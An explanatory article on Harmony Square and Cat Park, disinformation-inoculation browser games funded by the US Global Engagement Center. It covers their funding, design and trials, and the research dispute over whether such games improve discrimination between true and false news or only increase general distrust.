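# Harmony Square and Cat Park: the prebunking games funded by the US Global Engagement Center

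## Who paid for the games, and how they are meant to work

Harmony Square (2020) and Cat Park (2022) are free browser games about disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose. In a session of ten to fifteen minutes, the player runs a manipulation campaign in a fictional town, provoking residents and inventing conspiracies, and sees the town fall apart as a result. Both games were supported by the Global Engagement Center (GEC), a now-closed US State Department office that worked against foreign propaganda. Psychologists at the University of Cambridge helped create the games and tested them in trials. The approach is called prebunking because it prepares people for misleading content before they see it, unlike debunking, which corrects the content afterwards.

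### The Global Engagement Center and its mandate

The GEC was an interagency body inside the State Department. President Obama set it up by executive order in March 2016, at first to counter the propaganda of violent extremists. That December, Congress extended its remit to disinformation from foreign states and gave it the power to make grants, through Section 1287 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2017, one of the yearly laws that set US defence policy. From 2018, with money from the Defense Department, the GEC could pay civil society groups, media producers, private companies and academics for work against disinformation. Congress required that the money go only towards "countering foreign propaganda and misinformation that threatens United States national security".

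Most of this history comes from the House Committee on Small Business (2024), whose staff wrote their report as an attack on the GEC, accusing it of feeding a "censorship-industrial complex". The statutes and award figures the report reproduces are still useful and don't depend on that conclusion.

A game that teaches people abroad to recognise manipulation fits the wording of section 1287 fairly easily. At a talk summarised by The Washington Institute, the GEC presented Harmony Square in those terms, as a way to build resilience in audiences that propagandists are likely to target. Americans can also play the game, since it is on a free website.

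The GEC's Technology Engagement Team, which dealt with the technological side of disinformation and with the tech industry, was responsible for Cat Park. The Global Engagement Center's *Cat Park* (2022), a publicity kit for embassies, lists the team's staff as contacts. Much of the team's work was looking for tools that other people had built. At a kickoff event in May 2018, the GEC and its guests agreed to hold short technology demonstrations over the following six months, according to Yuma News Now's *The Global Engagement Center's Technology Series to Counter Foreign Propaganda and Disinformation* (2018). At the GEC's fortnightly Tech Demo Series, developers showed more than 100 technologies, some of them meant to build "psychological resilience". The Testbed ran alongside the series and had three stages: an evaluation, an assessment, and then a practical test by a government office or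 another partner. Thirty-three tools reached the practical test. The team collected its findings on Disinfo Cloud, a searchable website that listed 365 tools by December 2021 and included gamified education as a category. Park Advisors, a small Virginia contractor, designed the Testbed for the GEC and was also a partner on Harmony Square.

### Partners and money

*Breaking Harmony Square* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020), the paper that introduced the first game, credits the Dutch media collective DROG, the design agency Gusmanson, Park Advisors, the GEC and the Department of Homeland Security. The partner within the department was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose work includes protecting elections from interference. CISA
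contributed a model of how foreign states interfere in elections. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who provided the theory and ran the trial, are Cambridge psychologists, and van der Linden directs the university's Social Decision-Making Lab. The UK Cabinet Office helped with lesson plans and promotional material, according to a State Department memo that Piper (2022) described in a critical article for the news site Just the News.

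The makers of Harmony Square do not give its cost in their accounts of the game. The nearest figure comes from the House committee. In fiscal year 2018 the GEC awarded Park Advisors more than $6 million, and Park Advisors passed part of it on to twelve other organisations. The committee's list of these sums includes $250,000 for "DROG ADTAC", which ties for the largest. That may be the game's budget, or include it, since DROG, Park Advisors and the GEC were all partners in Harmony Square. But the list does not mention the game, and DROG may have done something else for the money. The Daily Caller News Foundation also reported a $1,500 federal award for a Slovenian translation of the game.

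Cat Park came from a slightly different group. *How to "inoculate" against multimodal misinformation* (Neylan, Biddlestone and colleagues, 2023) lists the Dutch studio Tilt, Gusmanson, the GEC and the US Embassy in The Hague, but not CISA or Park Advisors. The Cambridge lab was again involved, and Julian Neylan, the paper's first author, worked at Tilt.

In RealClearPolicy's *State Dept Paid $275K for Video Game to "Counter Disinformation"*, the spending watchdog OpenTheBooks put the cost of Cat Park at $275,000. That matches a federal funding notice from July 2021, U.S. Embassy The Hague's *Funding for New Counter-Disinformation Game*. The embassy offered up to $275,000 for a game for players aged 15 and over, first in English and Dutch, then in French, and then in a fourth language to be chosen later. The notice doesn't mention Cat Park or Tilt. But Cat Park came out fifteen months later,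 for the same age group, in English, Dutch, French and Russian, with the same embassy as a partner, so there is little doubt that this was the competition Tilt won.

The $275,000 in the funding notice was a ceiling, so "up to $275,000" is the safer wording. Only the award record would show how much the embassy finally paid, and such records can be hard to trace. In *Where the money went*, networkaffects noted that USAspending, the federal spending database, leaves some foreign recipients unnamed.

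It is also not quite clear whose money it was. The Global Engagement Center's *Educators' Toolkit*, a lesson plan for teachers outside the United States, describes Cat Park as the product of a GEC grant to Tilt. The memo that Piper saw credits the GEC and the embassy jointly, and the embassy's public affairs section invited the applications. Perhaps the GEC supplied the money and the embassy ran the competition, but none of these documents says so explicitly.

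The embassy asked applicants for a game that "incorporates active inoculation theory" and whose main activity would simulate common disinformation and propaganda work. It also wanted a design that later versions could extend to violent extremism and health misinformation.

### Inoculation theory

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the 1960s from an analogy with vaccines. The weakened pathogen in a vaccine prompts the body to make antibodies, which let it fight off the real pathogen later. McGuire thought people might build up resistance to persuasion in a similar way.

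The procedure combines a warning, a weakened dose of the deception and a refutation. For example, a town might be about to vote on a new bridge, and opponents plan to hand out a leaflet in which an "engineer" who has never studied engineering predicts that it will collapse. To inoculate the residents, someone first warns them that others will soon try to deceive them, which gives them a reason to be on guard. The residents then see a version of the engineer's claim that is too weak to persuade anyone, along with an explanation of what is wrong with it. When the real leaflet arrives, they already know how to argue against it and are motivated to do so.

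Most inoculation research has dealt with single issues, as in this example. This requires someone to know each claim in advance, and there are far too many claims. The Cambridge group therefore moved from claims to manipulation techniques, the recurring methods that people use to mislead others, such as passing someone off as an expert. Residents who have learned to ask whether an expert is really an expert can ask the same about the next leaflet, whatever its subject. Psychologists call this technique-based (or logic-based) inoculation, and Roozenbeek and van der Linden hope that it gives "broad-spectrum resistance".

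Learning to distrust a manipulation technique does not by itself teach people to tell true from false, because truthful posts can also be angry or one-sided. Neylan and colleagues acknowledge that real news stories contain some bias and manipulation.

The role of the person being inoculated also changed. Instead of passively reading a warning and a rebuttal, people in active inoculation produce the arguments or the manipulative content themselves. Roozenbeek and van der Linden trace this idea to a 1961 paper by McGuire and Papageorgis. People are expected to remember better what they have worked out for themselves, so the resistance should last longer. In its notes for teachers, the Global Engagement Center says more simply that people who make decisions during an experience are more likely to understand it and to feel that it matters.

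A game is a convenient way to get people to do this. Roozenbeek and van der Linden had already built one, Bad News, in which the player acts as a producer of fake news and meets each technique in a mild form, in a setting where it can do no harm. Harmony Square and Cat Park both follow that pattern, as does Go Viral!, a game about COVID-19 conspiracy theories that the same team worked on with the UK Cabinet Office. Unlike Bad News, Harmony Square is an election game, and it concentrates on how misinformation feeds hostility between political groups.

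Of McGuire's three parts, the warning and the weakened dose are easier to find in these games than the refutation. The premise serves as the warning, because a player who accepts a job spreading disinformation knows what is coming. The weakened dose is the content the player makes and posts. For the refutation, Harmony Square shows the damage and, as Neylan and colleagues put it, leaves players to ponder what they have done. No one explains what is wrong with each post, so much depends on the player drawing the right conclusion.

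### Harmony Square

The player starts work as Chief Disinformation Officer in a small, peaceful neighbourhood whose residents have what Roozenbeek and van der Linden call "a healthy obsession with democracy". The job is to ruin the neighbourhood by turning its residents against each other while collecting as many "likes" as possible. The player shares messages on a made-up social network, and a news ticker at the top of the screen runs comic headlines. In scenes described in the University of Cambridge's launch statement, the player baits the square's living statue, spreads falsehoods about a candidate for the post of "bear controller", and sets up a disreputable news site to attack the local TV anchor.

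There are four levels, Trolling, Emotion, Amplification and Escalation, and over the course of them the square goes from calm to mayhem. They cover five techniques:

- trolling, which means provoking people on purpose so that they react with outrage
- emotional language, which makes people afraid or angry about a topic
- artificial amplification, in which bots, fake likes and bought followers make a message look more popular than it is
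- conspiracy theories, which blame events on a small, secretive and malicious group
- polarisation, which means playing up the differences between groups

Conspiracy theories and polarisation have no level of their own.

The silliness is deliberate. It keeps the dose of manipulation weak, since players are unlikely to come away with a real grudge against a fictional bear controller. Roozenbeek and van der Linden also expect it to lower reactance, the resistance people feel when they suspect someone is trying to improve them. Because the town and its quarrels are invented, players on the left and right have no position of their own to defend.

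CISA had already tried something similar. In 2019 it ran a campaign that explained foreign interference through an argument about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The point of so trivial an issue was to let people look at the method without taking sides. CISA broke the method down into five steps, and Harmony Square follows the same playbook. Roozenbeek and van der Linden match three of the steps to levels of the game:

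| CISA's step | Level of Harmony Square |
|---|---|
| Targeting divisive issues | Trolling and Emotion |
| Moving accounts into place | No match given |
| Amplifying and distorting the conversation | Amplification |
| Making the mainstream | No match given |
| Taking the conversation into the real world | Escalation |

In the early levels, the player turns a neutral matter into a heated one. The Amplification level adds bots and fake accounts, and by the Escalation level the online quarrel has become action in the streets. The steps with no matching level are the quieter ones, such as preparing accounts long before anyone uses them, which would be hard to make entertaining in a ten-minute game.

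Roozenbeek and van der Linden point out that Harmony Square has less to offer in countries without free elections, because it is set in a democracy and its plot is about political campaigning. That restriction is awkward for the Global Engagement Center, which wanted to reach people exposed to Russian propaganda, some of whom live in such countries.

### Cat Park

Cat Park has more of a story. The player is new in town, and the city government is planning a park for cats. Four locals show the player around and draw them into a campaign against the park, and each local teaches them a trick. The GEC's notes for teachers name the locals, and Piper describes most of the scenes.

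Melonie writes headlines that use emotional words, exaggeration and capital letters to provoke outrage over a municipal project, for example "City prioritizes elitist pets over improving city roads". Marvin, a nervous hot-dog vendor, believes that the mayor belongs to a secret cult of cat worshippers. He lacks evidence, so the player fakes it by adding cult symbols and a bribe to pictures, then shares them on an app called Friendly. Madison makes memes, and one of the images the player can choose shows a boy reading *1984* upside down. Magnus's part comes last and involves another doctored photograph of the mayor and a call to act against corrupt politicians.

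Three of the tasks are small games about images. In one, the player alters existing images to support a conspiracy theory. In another, the player combines preset texts and images into memes to spread the campaign's story. In the third, the player instead looks for signs that someone else has altered an image, such as a duplicated object or a partly erased figure.

The campaign ends in the violent destruction of the park. A private eye then breaks into the player's home and reveals that one of the player's guides is a billionaire who wanted to get the land cheaply, and that the supposed grassroots movement was working for him. The player can now try to make amends by confessing to the hoax with the same digital tools and by using countermeasures such as fact-checking.

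Neylan and colleagues describe the moral as being that misinformation can be destructive even in a good cause, such as stopping a wasteful use of public money. Critics of the GEC read the plot as a lesson in distrusting anyone who protests against the government.

Cat Park's five techniques have the same names as Harmony Square's, but amplification means something different. In Harmony Square it means using bots and fake followers, while in Cat Park the player makes a message as shareable as possible, which ordinary users do every day without breaking any rules.

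The larger addition is the use of pictures. Neylan and colleagues argue that most research on misinformation has dealt with text, although images and videos often spread further and people tend to find them more credible. The game covers only still images. Its makers judged crude picture edits to be more common at the time than convincing fake video, and they did not test players on video either. That judgement dates from 2023, and it is weaker now that image and video generators have improved. Players learn to look for duplicated objects and half-erased figures, which are signs of clumsy editing by hand and are of little help in recognising a picture generated entirely by AI.

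Cat Park also withholds the warning that Harmony Square gives in its first minute. In Harmony Square, the player is a Chief Disinformation Officer and knows that the job is dishonest. In Cat Park, the player is a newcomer who joins what looks like a local protest and discovers only near the end who was coaching whom. This is arguably closer to how people get drawn into real campaigns, and it makes for a better story. Nathan Grayson, who played both games for Aftermath's *The US Government Is Offering Millions Of Dollars For A Game*, found Cat Park more effective, partly because of the late revelation and partly because it lets the player mess around with headlines and memes. But Grayson also thought games of this kind were a little dated and at times close to a lecture. Under inoculation theory the delay is risky, because players are supposed to be warned before they are exposed to manipulation.

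Cat Park includes some of the refutation that Harmony Square lacks, because the player can try to undo the damage. The attempt only partly succeeds, which Neylan and colleagues connect with the continued influence effect, the finding that people often go on believing a falsehood after it has been corrected. In the teachers' notes, the private eye's part seems to belong to a character called Carmen. The GEC explains that her efforts have so little effect because the lies have already influenced people, and convinced believers see anyone who challenges the conspiracy as part of it. The GEC also cautions that people who learn how easily a photograph can be faked may stop trusting photographs altogether, and it asks teachers to watch for the tendency "to not believe anything".

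## What the trials of the two games found

Psychologists at Cambridge have published one randomised trial of each game. In both trials, people who played the game lowered their ratings of manipulative posts more than people who played Tetris did, and they also became less willing to share the posts. Both trials ended on the day people played.

### The Harmony Square trial

For *Breaking Harmony Square*, Roozenbeek and van der Linden recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The final sample of 681 consisted of 296 people who played the game to the end and 385 who played Tetris for about ten minutes. Before and after playing, everyone rated the same 16 social media posts on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). They rated how reliable each post was, how confident they were in that judgement, and how likely they were to forward the post.

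All 16 posts were manipulative. Eight had already gone viral, including a rumour about a girl kidnapped in a theme park. The researchers made up the other eight so nobody could have seen them before. Trolling, emotional language, conspiracy theories and polarisation had four posts each, while artificial amplification, the game's fifth technique, had none. The political posts leaned left and right in equal numbers.

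The researchers measured the game's effect with d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect on reliability ratings was 0.51 for the viral posts and 0.54 for the invented ones. Players also became more confident in their judgements (d = 0.30 for both sets) and less willing to share the posts (d = 0.28 and 0.27).

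The effect was largest for invented posts with emotional language (0.53) and smallest for invented posts about polarisation (0.17). It was 0.26 for both sets of conspiracy posts. Perhaps these polarisation and conspiracy effects were smaller because neither topic has its own level in the game. But each figure is based on only two posts, and Roozenbeek and van der Linden did not adjust for the number of tests they ran.

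Political ideology made no detectable difference to how far players' reliability ratings fell, which is encouraging for a game about elections. But the participants leaned somewhat left, averaging 3.13 on a scale from 1 (very left-wing) to 7 (very right-wing), so the trial could have missed a modest difference. They were also young and well educated, and 46% of them lived in the United States, although the Global Engagement Center was supposed to reach audiences abroad.

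The two groups are unequal because players had to enter a code shown at the end of Harmony Square to continue with the study. The researchers excluded 78 people, about a fifth of the game group, who entered the wrong code or none, because they couldn't be sure these people had played the whole game. Tetris players didn't need a code. Dropping people from only one group weakens the randomisation, since those who finish a game about disinformation may be more patient or more interested in the subject. In the appendix, Roozenbeek and van der Linden report that the excluded players were slightly more right-wing but did not otherwise differ meaningfully from the rest. The exclusions probably don't explain the result, because even if all 78 had changed no more than the Tetris players did, the effect on the viral posts would be about 0.4 instead of about 0.5.

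### The Cat Park trial

Neylan and colleagues repeated the design with Cat Park, using the same 16 posts and the same three questions. Their 380 participants, again recruited through Prolific, came from English-speaking countries other than the United States. The researchers dropped 18 of the 199 people in the game group who had left the survey blank, so they compared 181 Cat Park players with 199 Tetris players.

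The effect on reliability was much larger this time (d = 0.95), and there was also an effect on willingness to share (d = 0.54). Both effects remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender, education, politics and news habits.

Confidence rose by 0.11 points among Cat Park players and by 0.02 among Tetris players, a difference that could easily be chance. The Global Engagement Center lists greater confidence as one of the game's three objectives, so the game fell short on that one. Neylan and colleagues suggest that seeing how easily pictures can be doctored leaves people less sure of themselves. They also note that overconfidence may make people easier to mislead, in which case the lack of a gain matters little.

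Players were also no more motivated than the control group to counter misinformation when they saw it. The researchers added this question because Cat Park ends with the player trying to undo the damage. This result fits poorly with inoculation theory, in which the warning is supposed to motivate people to resist. Neylan and colleagues suggest that people who volunteer for such a study may already be highly motivated, leaving little room for improvement.

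The researchers did not separately test Cat Park's main novelty, its work with images. They used the posts chosen for Harmony Square, which does not teach players to look for signs of photo editing. They asked people how confident they were that they could identify manipulated images, but do not report the answers in their results.

### What the effect sizes mean

Harmony Square players' ratings of the viral posts fell from 3.23 to 2.71, a drop of 0.52 points. Tetris players' ratings also fell, from 3.28 to 3.12, a drop of 0.16 points, although Roozenbeek and van der Linden had expected no change in that group. Perhaps people are a little more critical of a post when they see it a second time. The effect of the game is therefore the difference between the two drops, 0.36 points.

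Whether 0.36 is a lot depends on how much people's changes vary anyway. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically lie from the average, was 0.77 for the players' changes and 0.66 for the Tetris players', or about 0.71 for the two groups together. Dividing 0.36 by 0.71 gives the published d of 0.51. The other reliability results work the same way:

| Posts rated | Fall, game group | Fall, Tetris group | Gap | Combined spread | d |
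|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square, viral posts | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Harmony Square, invented posts | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Cat Park, all 16 posts | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

(The Cat Park figures give 0.93 when divided as printed. The difference is due to rounding.)

Cat Park's d of 0.95 is nearly twice Harmony Square's 0.51, but its gap in points is only about one and a half times as large. The rest of the difference comes from the smaller spread in Cat Park's ratings. With the spread of 0.71 from the first row, Cat Park's d would be about 0.76. The spread may be smaller partly because Neylan and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over all 16 posts, while Roozenbeek and van der Linden averaged over eight at a time, and averages over more posts vary less. Cat Park still seems to have had the stronger effect, but comparing the two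 d values exaggerates the difference. The two trials also drew on different populations, so the difference may not be due to the games at all.

Both effects amount to around half a point or less on a seven-point scale. Most people did not believe the posts even before playing. In the Harmony Square trial, the game mostly increased existing doubt, since only one of the 16 posts had an average rating above the neutral point of 4 before anyone played. That was a viral post about polarisation, and players' average rating of it fell from 4.15 to 3.30.

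### The publicised percentages

When Harmony Square came out, the University of Cambridge announced that the game had reduced the perceived reliability of misinformation by 16% and willingness to share it by 11%. Neither percentage appears in the paper's main results, but both can be calculated from the average ratings in its appendix. Players' reliability ratings of the viral posts fell by 0.52 from an average of 3.23, or 16%. Their willingness to share those posts fell by 0.25 from 2.26, or 11%.

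These figures compare the players only with their own earlier answers. The Tetris group's ratings fell by about 5% for reliability and 4% for sharing. Subtracting those declines leaves a fall of about 11% in reliability ratings and 7% in willingness to share that is due to the game.

A percentage is also an odd way to describe a change on this scale, because the lowest answer is 1. If the seven answers were numbered 0 to 6, the same responses would give a fall of 23% instead of 16%.

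Van der Linden also said in the university's announcement that 63% of people who played would go on to find misinformation significantly less reliable, compared with 37% of those who did not. Those numbers match a standard conversion of d = 0.54 into a correlation, here 0.26, half of which is added to 50% for players and subtracted from 50% for non-players. The conversion assumes that exactly half of all participants count as improved, whatever threshold that requires. So the 63% illustrates the effect size, and the researchers did not count how many players had changed their minds.

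The University of Cambridge's announcement also misdescribed the test. People rated the same 16 posts before and after playing, not "another series" afterward as the announcement said, and the posts it described as real were real examples of misinformation.

Cat Park's figures are harder to trace. In its lesson plan, the Global Engagement Center claimed that, compared with a control group, playing the game raised people's chances of spotting disinformation by 19 percentage points and cut their chances of wanting to share it by 15. Percentage points would make sense if the researchers had counted how many people in each group spotted the disinformation. But the published trial has only average ratings, so these may be relative changes, like Harmony Square's, mislabelled as percentage points.

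Checking this requires dividing the Cat Park falls by the players' starting averages, which Neylan and colleagues don't report in their article. The Harmony Square averages for the same 16 posts, about 3.1 for reliability and 2.2 for sharing, are a rough substitute. By this estimate, Cat Park players' reliability ratings fell by 21%, or 17% after subtracting the Tetris group's fall, so 19% is roughly right. Willingness to share fell by 12%, or 10% after the subtraction, which is well below 15%. The sharing figure would fit if Cat Park's participants had started at about 1.8, which is quite possible in a different sample but is still a guess.

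The published results do not support the claim that players were 19 percentage points more likely to spot disinformation. The lesson plan links to the table of average ratings from the Harmony Square trial, which does not show where the plan's numbers came from. The GEC calls its source "an initial study", so the numbers may come from an earlier analysis.

### Weaknesses of the trials

Neither trial included any true or neutral posts, so the results cannot show whether players became warier of manipulation in particular or of all posts. Neylan and colleagues concede this but argue that the games are meant to teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, not to sort good content from bad, and that some extra scepticism towards those techniques is healthy even when the news is true.

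The trials measured sharing by asking people what they would do. It is easy to say in a survey that one would not forward a post, and average willingness to share was low from the start. Nobody observed what the players later shared on their own accounts.

Repeating the same posts is a different problem, because someone who has just spent ten minutes learning about trolling can guess what answer the researchers hope for when the same provocative post appears again. Tetris gives players no such hint, so it controls for the time spent playing but not for the hint. Neylan and colleagues reply that an earlier study of the game Bad News got the same results whether or not the posts were repeated, and that other researchers found little sign of people adjusting their survey answers even when told the study's purpose.

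Using new posts the second time also has drawbacks. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Bad News players rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards. Their ratings of false headlines fell significantly when set A came first, but not when set B did. The researchers suspected that the two sets had not been equally believable from the start. Repeating the posts is defensible because it avoids this problem, but it does not remove the worry about guessing.

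The people who ran the trials also had a stake in the games. Roozenbeek and van der Linden were responsible for Harmony Square's content, and DROG, one of the partners in the game, paid Roozenbeek for that work. They disclose this in *Breaking Harmony Square* and state that neither DROG nor the two US government partners helped design, analyse or write up the study. Neylan worked at Tilt, the studio that made Cat Park, and Roozenbeek and van der Linden also co-authored that game's trial. Both teams put their data online so that others can check the analysis, but this does not make up for the lack of an independent trial.

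FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications. Its entry for *Breaking Harmony Square* lists only one, the Cat Park trial, and records the outcome as mixed. That seems fair, since the trial reproduced the effects on reliability and sharing but not the gain in confidence. But the Cat Park trial tested a different game, so the atlas lists no replication that used Harmony Square itself.

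### How long the effect lasts

Roozenbeek and van der Linden did not follow up their players to see whether the effects lasted, but they were optimistic because earlier research on Bad News had found effects that could last for months. According to the review *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, the Bad News effect lasted when the researchers tested people regularly, but without the tests it was gone after two months. The tests themselves seem to have reminded people of what they had learned.

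The best evidence so far comes from *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), which reports five experiments with 11,759 people in the United States. The experiments used a text, a game and short videos. The game was Bad News, so the results apply to Harmony Square and Cat Park only by analogy, though a close one. The text defended one fact, the scientific consensus on climate change, while the game taught six manipulation techniques and the videos taught one, emotional language.

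Some participants also received a booster about ten days later. Those in the text group read the text again, and those in the game group played a five-minute version in which they practised three techniques of their choice. There were three booster videos: a repeat of the original, one that reminded people of the threat, and one that reviewed how to spot emotional language.

| Format | d at once | d after 8–9 days | d after 29 days | d after 29 days, with booster |
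|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game (Bad News) | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Comparing the columns is safer than comparing the rows, because each format had its own outcome measure. People in the text experiment estimated how many climate scientists agree, those in the game experiment rated how reliable misleading posts were, and those in the video experiment had to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

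The game had a large effect immediately after play, but about two-thirds of it had disappeared nine days later, and the rest could have been due to chance. Maertens and colleagues do not conclude that the effect had vanished. So many people failed to return that the groups averaged 135 people instead of the planned 220, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

The Bad News booster improved people's memory of what the game had taught them but had no significant effect on their ratings at 29 days. The most successful booster was the video that reviewed how to spot emotional language. The video that only reminded people of the threat had little effect. Across the experiments, people's memory of the lesson predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt, and the boosters had no clear effect on motivation. This fits the Cat Park trial, where players gave the posts lower ratings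 without feeling any more motivated.

The results for video are less settled than they appear in the table. Maertens and colleagues also write that the videos' effect lost significance within two weeks without a booster. The people in the table's video row had rated posts right after watching, which the researchers count as a booster.

In its lesson plan for Cat Park, the Global Engagement Center promised "a deeper and more lasting psychological resistance" and told teachers that games build it better than videos or text. Newer experiments suggest that the effects of videos and text last longer. The format may not be the cause, since a single fact is easier to remember than six techniques, and Maertens and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a text's effect faded faster than a game's when both taught techniques. Still, if a class plays Cat Park once, for 25 minutes, much of the benefit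 will probably fade within a couple of weeks.

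## Whether players judge better or only trust less

The original trials of Harmony Square and Cat Park used only manipulative posts, so they could not separate better judgement from general distrust. Psychologists separate the two by measuring discrimination, which is the ability to tell true items from false ones, and response bias, which is a tendency to call items true, or to call them false, regardless of their accuracy.

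### Two players with the same score

Suppose Anna and Ben each see 10 true posts and 10 false ones. Before playing a game, both believe 8 of the true posts and 4 of the false ones. Afterwards, both believe 2 of the false posts, but Anna believes 6 of the true posts while Ben still believes 8. A test with only false posts would give them the same score, even though Ben has become better at telling true from false and Anna has only become less trusting of posts in general.

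A common measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of true posts believed) − z(share of false posts believed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The measure of response bias, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and it is above zero for people who lean towards disbelief. The preregistration *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024) sets out both formulas for news ratings.

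| | True posts believed | False posts believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben before | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Anna after | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Ben after | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.68 | 0.00 |

The measure d′ describes how well one person separates true from false. It differs from the effect size d, which researchers can use to express how much that ability changed. Most of the figures below are d values of this kind.

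Ben's c rises too, because he believes fewer posts than before. So a shift towards disbelief is a bad sign when discrimination stays where it was, but not in itself. This matters especially because most of the news people see is true. In a feed of 95 true posts and 5 false ones, Anna and Ben would each have made about 21 mistakes at first. Ben would now make 20 and Anna 39. People also lean towards doubt already. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles and found that people are better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true (d = 0.32).

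Most of the game studies ask participants to rate posts from 1 to 7. The gap between the average ratings of true and false posts can grow even when participants get no better at telling them apart. Someone who rates every true post 5 and every false post 3, and later rates them 6 and 2, has doubled the gap, but already rated every true post above every false one. Critics of the games prefer receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which treats each point on the scale in turn as the line between "true" and "false". The area under the resulting curve is the chance that a person rates a random true post above a random false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

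Whether players appear to judge better can depend on the method of analysis. According to The Communication Initiative's summary, the Cambridge team reported in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* that 1,216 Bad News players had become significantly better at telling true from false. ROC analysis of the same experiment shows practically no change in that ability (d = 0.02).

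### The case against the games

The main challenge came from two psychologists at the University of Southampton. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, most of them by the Cambridge group. Players became slightly better at telling true news from fake (d = 0.17), but the control groups, who played Tetris or nothing, improved by 0.09, and the difference could easily be chance. Disbelief in general rose significantly more among the players (0.57) than in the control groups (0.16).

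The largest of the five papers, with 13,564 players in the reanalysis, did show a small gain in discrimination. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute it to the choice of posts. The study's researchers had invented the false posts, so players could not be sure about them, while the true ones were major news stories that nearly everyone already believed. If players simply became more suspicious of everything, they would therefore rate the false posts lower but barely change their ratings of the true ones.

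The paper's title is more definite than its results justify. The games had an estimated advantage of 0.08 over the control conditions, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.2 to a gain of about 0.4, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. The finding about general disbelief is much more certain.

Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), who were on neither side of the debate, reported new data in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*. Four teams of psychology undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada each tried to replicate an early Bad News study. They used 24 false posts and raised the number of true ones from three to eight. Of the 353 students who took part, 180 played Bad News and 173 played Tetris. Every team confirmed the original finding that players believe false posts less. But belief in true posts fell almost as much (d = 0.51, against 0.58 for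 false posts). Players did not get better at telling true posts from false ones, and the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on this ability than if it had one. Only one team found a slightly larger fall for false posts than for true ones, and its result was barely significant.

This study is probably the strongest evidence for the critics' view, because it used a control group and new posts, and its researchers had no stake in the game. However, the participants were all students at one university.

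One earlier study had stood out in the game's favour, finding that discrimination improved by 0.45 among 1,002 people in India after they played Bad News. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) repeated the study with 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for about half of them, and found no change in discrimination.

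General disbelief also did not change significantly, which fits poorly with the critics' account of what the game does. The new study did not confirm that the headlines explained the earlier gain either. If they had, people who saw the sets in the original order should have improved too, but they did not. Seabrooke and colleagues acknowledge that each set had only two true headlines, that the headlines had aged, and that their sample was too small to detect a very small effect.

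Seabrooke and colleagues also play down a gain among 516 Swedish pupils, whose average area under the curve rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played Bad News in class. They report an effect of d = 0.06, which they consider negligible, with p < .001. An effect that small would not normally be so significant with 516 people, so the d value may be on a different scale and the gain larger than it suggests. The lack of a control group is a better reason for caution.

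None of these critical studies tested Harmony Square or Cat Park. They are relevant to the two GEC games only because both games follow the pattern of Bad News.

### The reply from the games' defenders

In October 2025, several leading inoculation researchers, including Sander van der Linden, published a larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), covering 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It also separated discrimination from response bias, and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general, which contradicts the 2023 reanalysis on both points.

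The main strength of the reanalysis is its size. But the psychologist Tom Stafford notes in a newsletter on the dispute, *Helping people spot misinformation*, that all the data come from one extended research group. If the group's experiments share a flaw, adding more of them does not remove it. For instance, the false posts might show clearer signs of manipulation than most false posts in real life, so people could learn to spot them without getting much better at judging their own news feeds. Stafford does not know of any such flaw, and the reanalysis moved Stafford back towards thinking that inoculation works.

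A preprint that covers a wider range of approaches supports the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. This method compares several treatments at once, including pairs that no single experiment has compared directly. Neither inoculation nor media literacy training improved discrimination, and both made people more likely to call items false. Paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without making them more suspicious.

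The two meta-analyses have similar numbers of participants, so size alone is no reason to favor either. The preprint covers many kinds of intervention, so only some of its experiments can be about inoculation. Simchon and colleagues have more evidence on inoculation, but from a narrower group of researchers. Experiments by independent teams, with many true posts and a control group, would do more to resolve the disagreement than another reanalysis.

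The question is still open in publications from 2026. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, describe the evidence on inoculation games and videos as mixed and cite both reanalyses. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, separate out a third factor, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's own views. A player could become more suspicious only of the other side's posts, and an overall average would not show this.

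### Harmony Square with true posts

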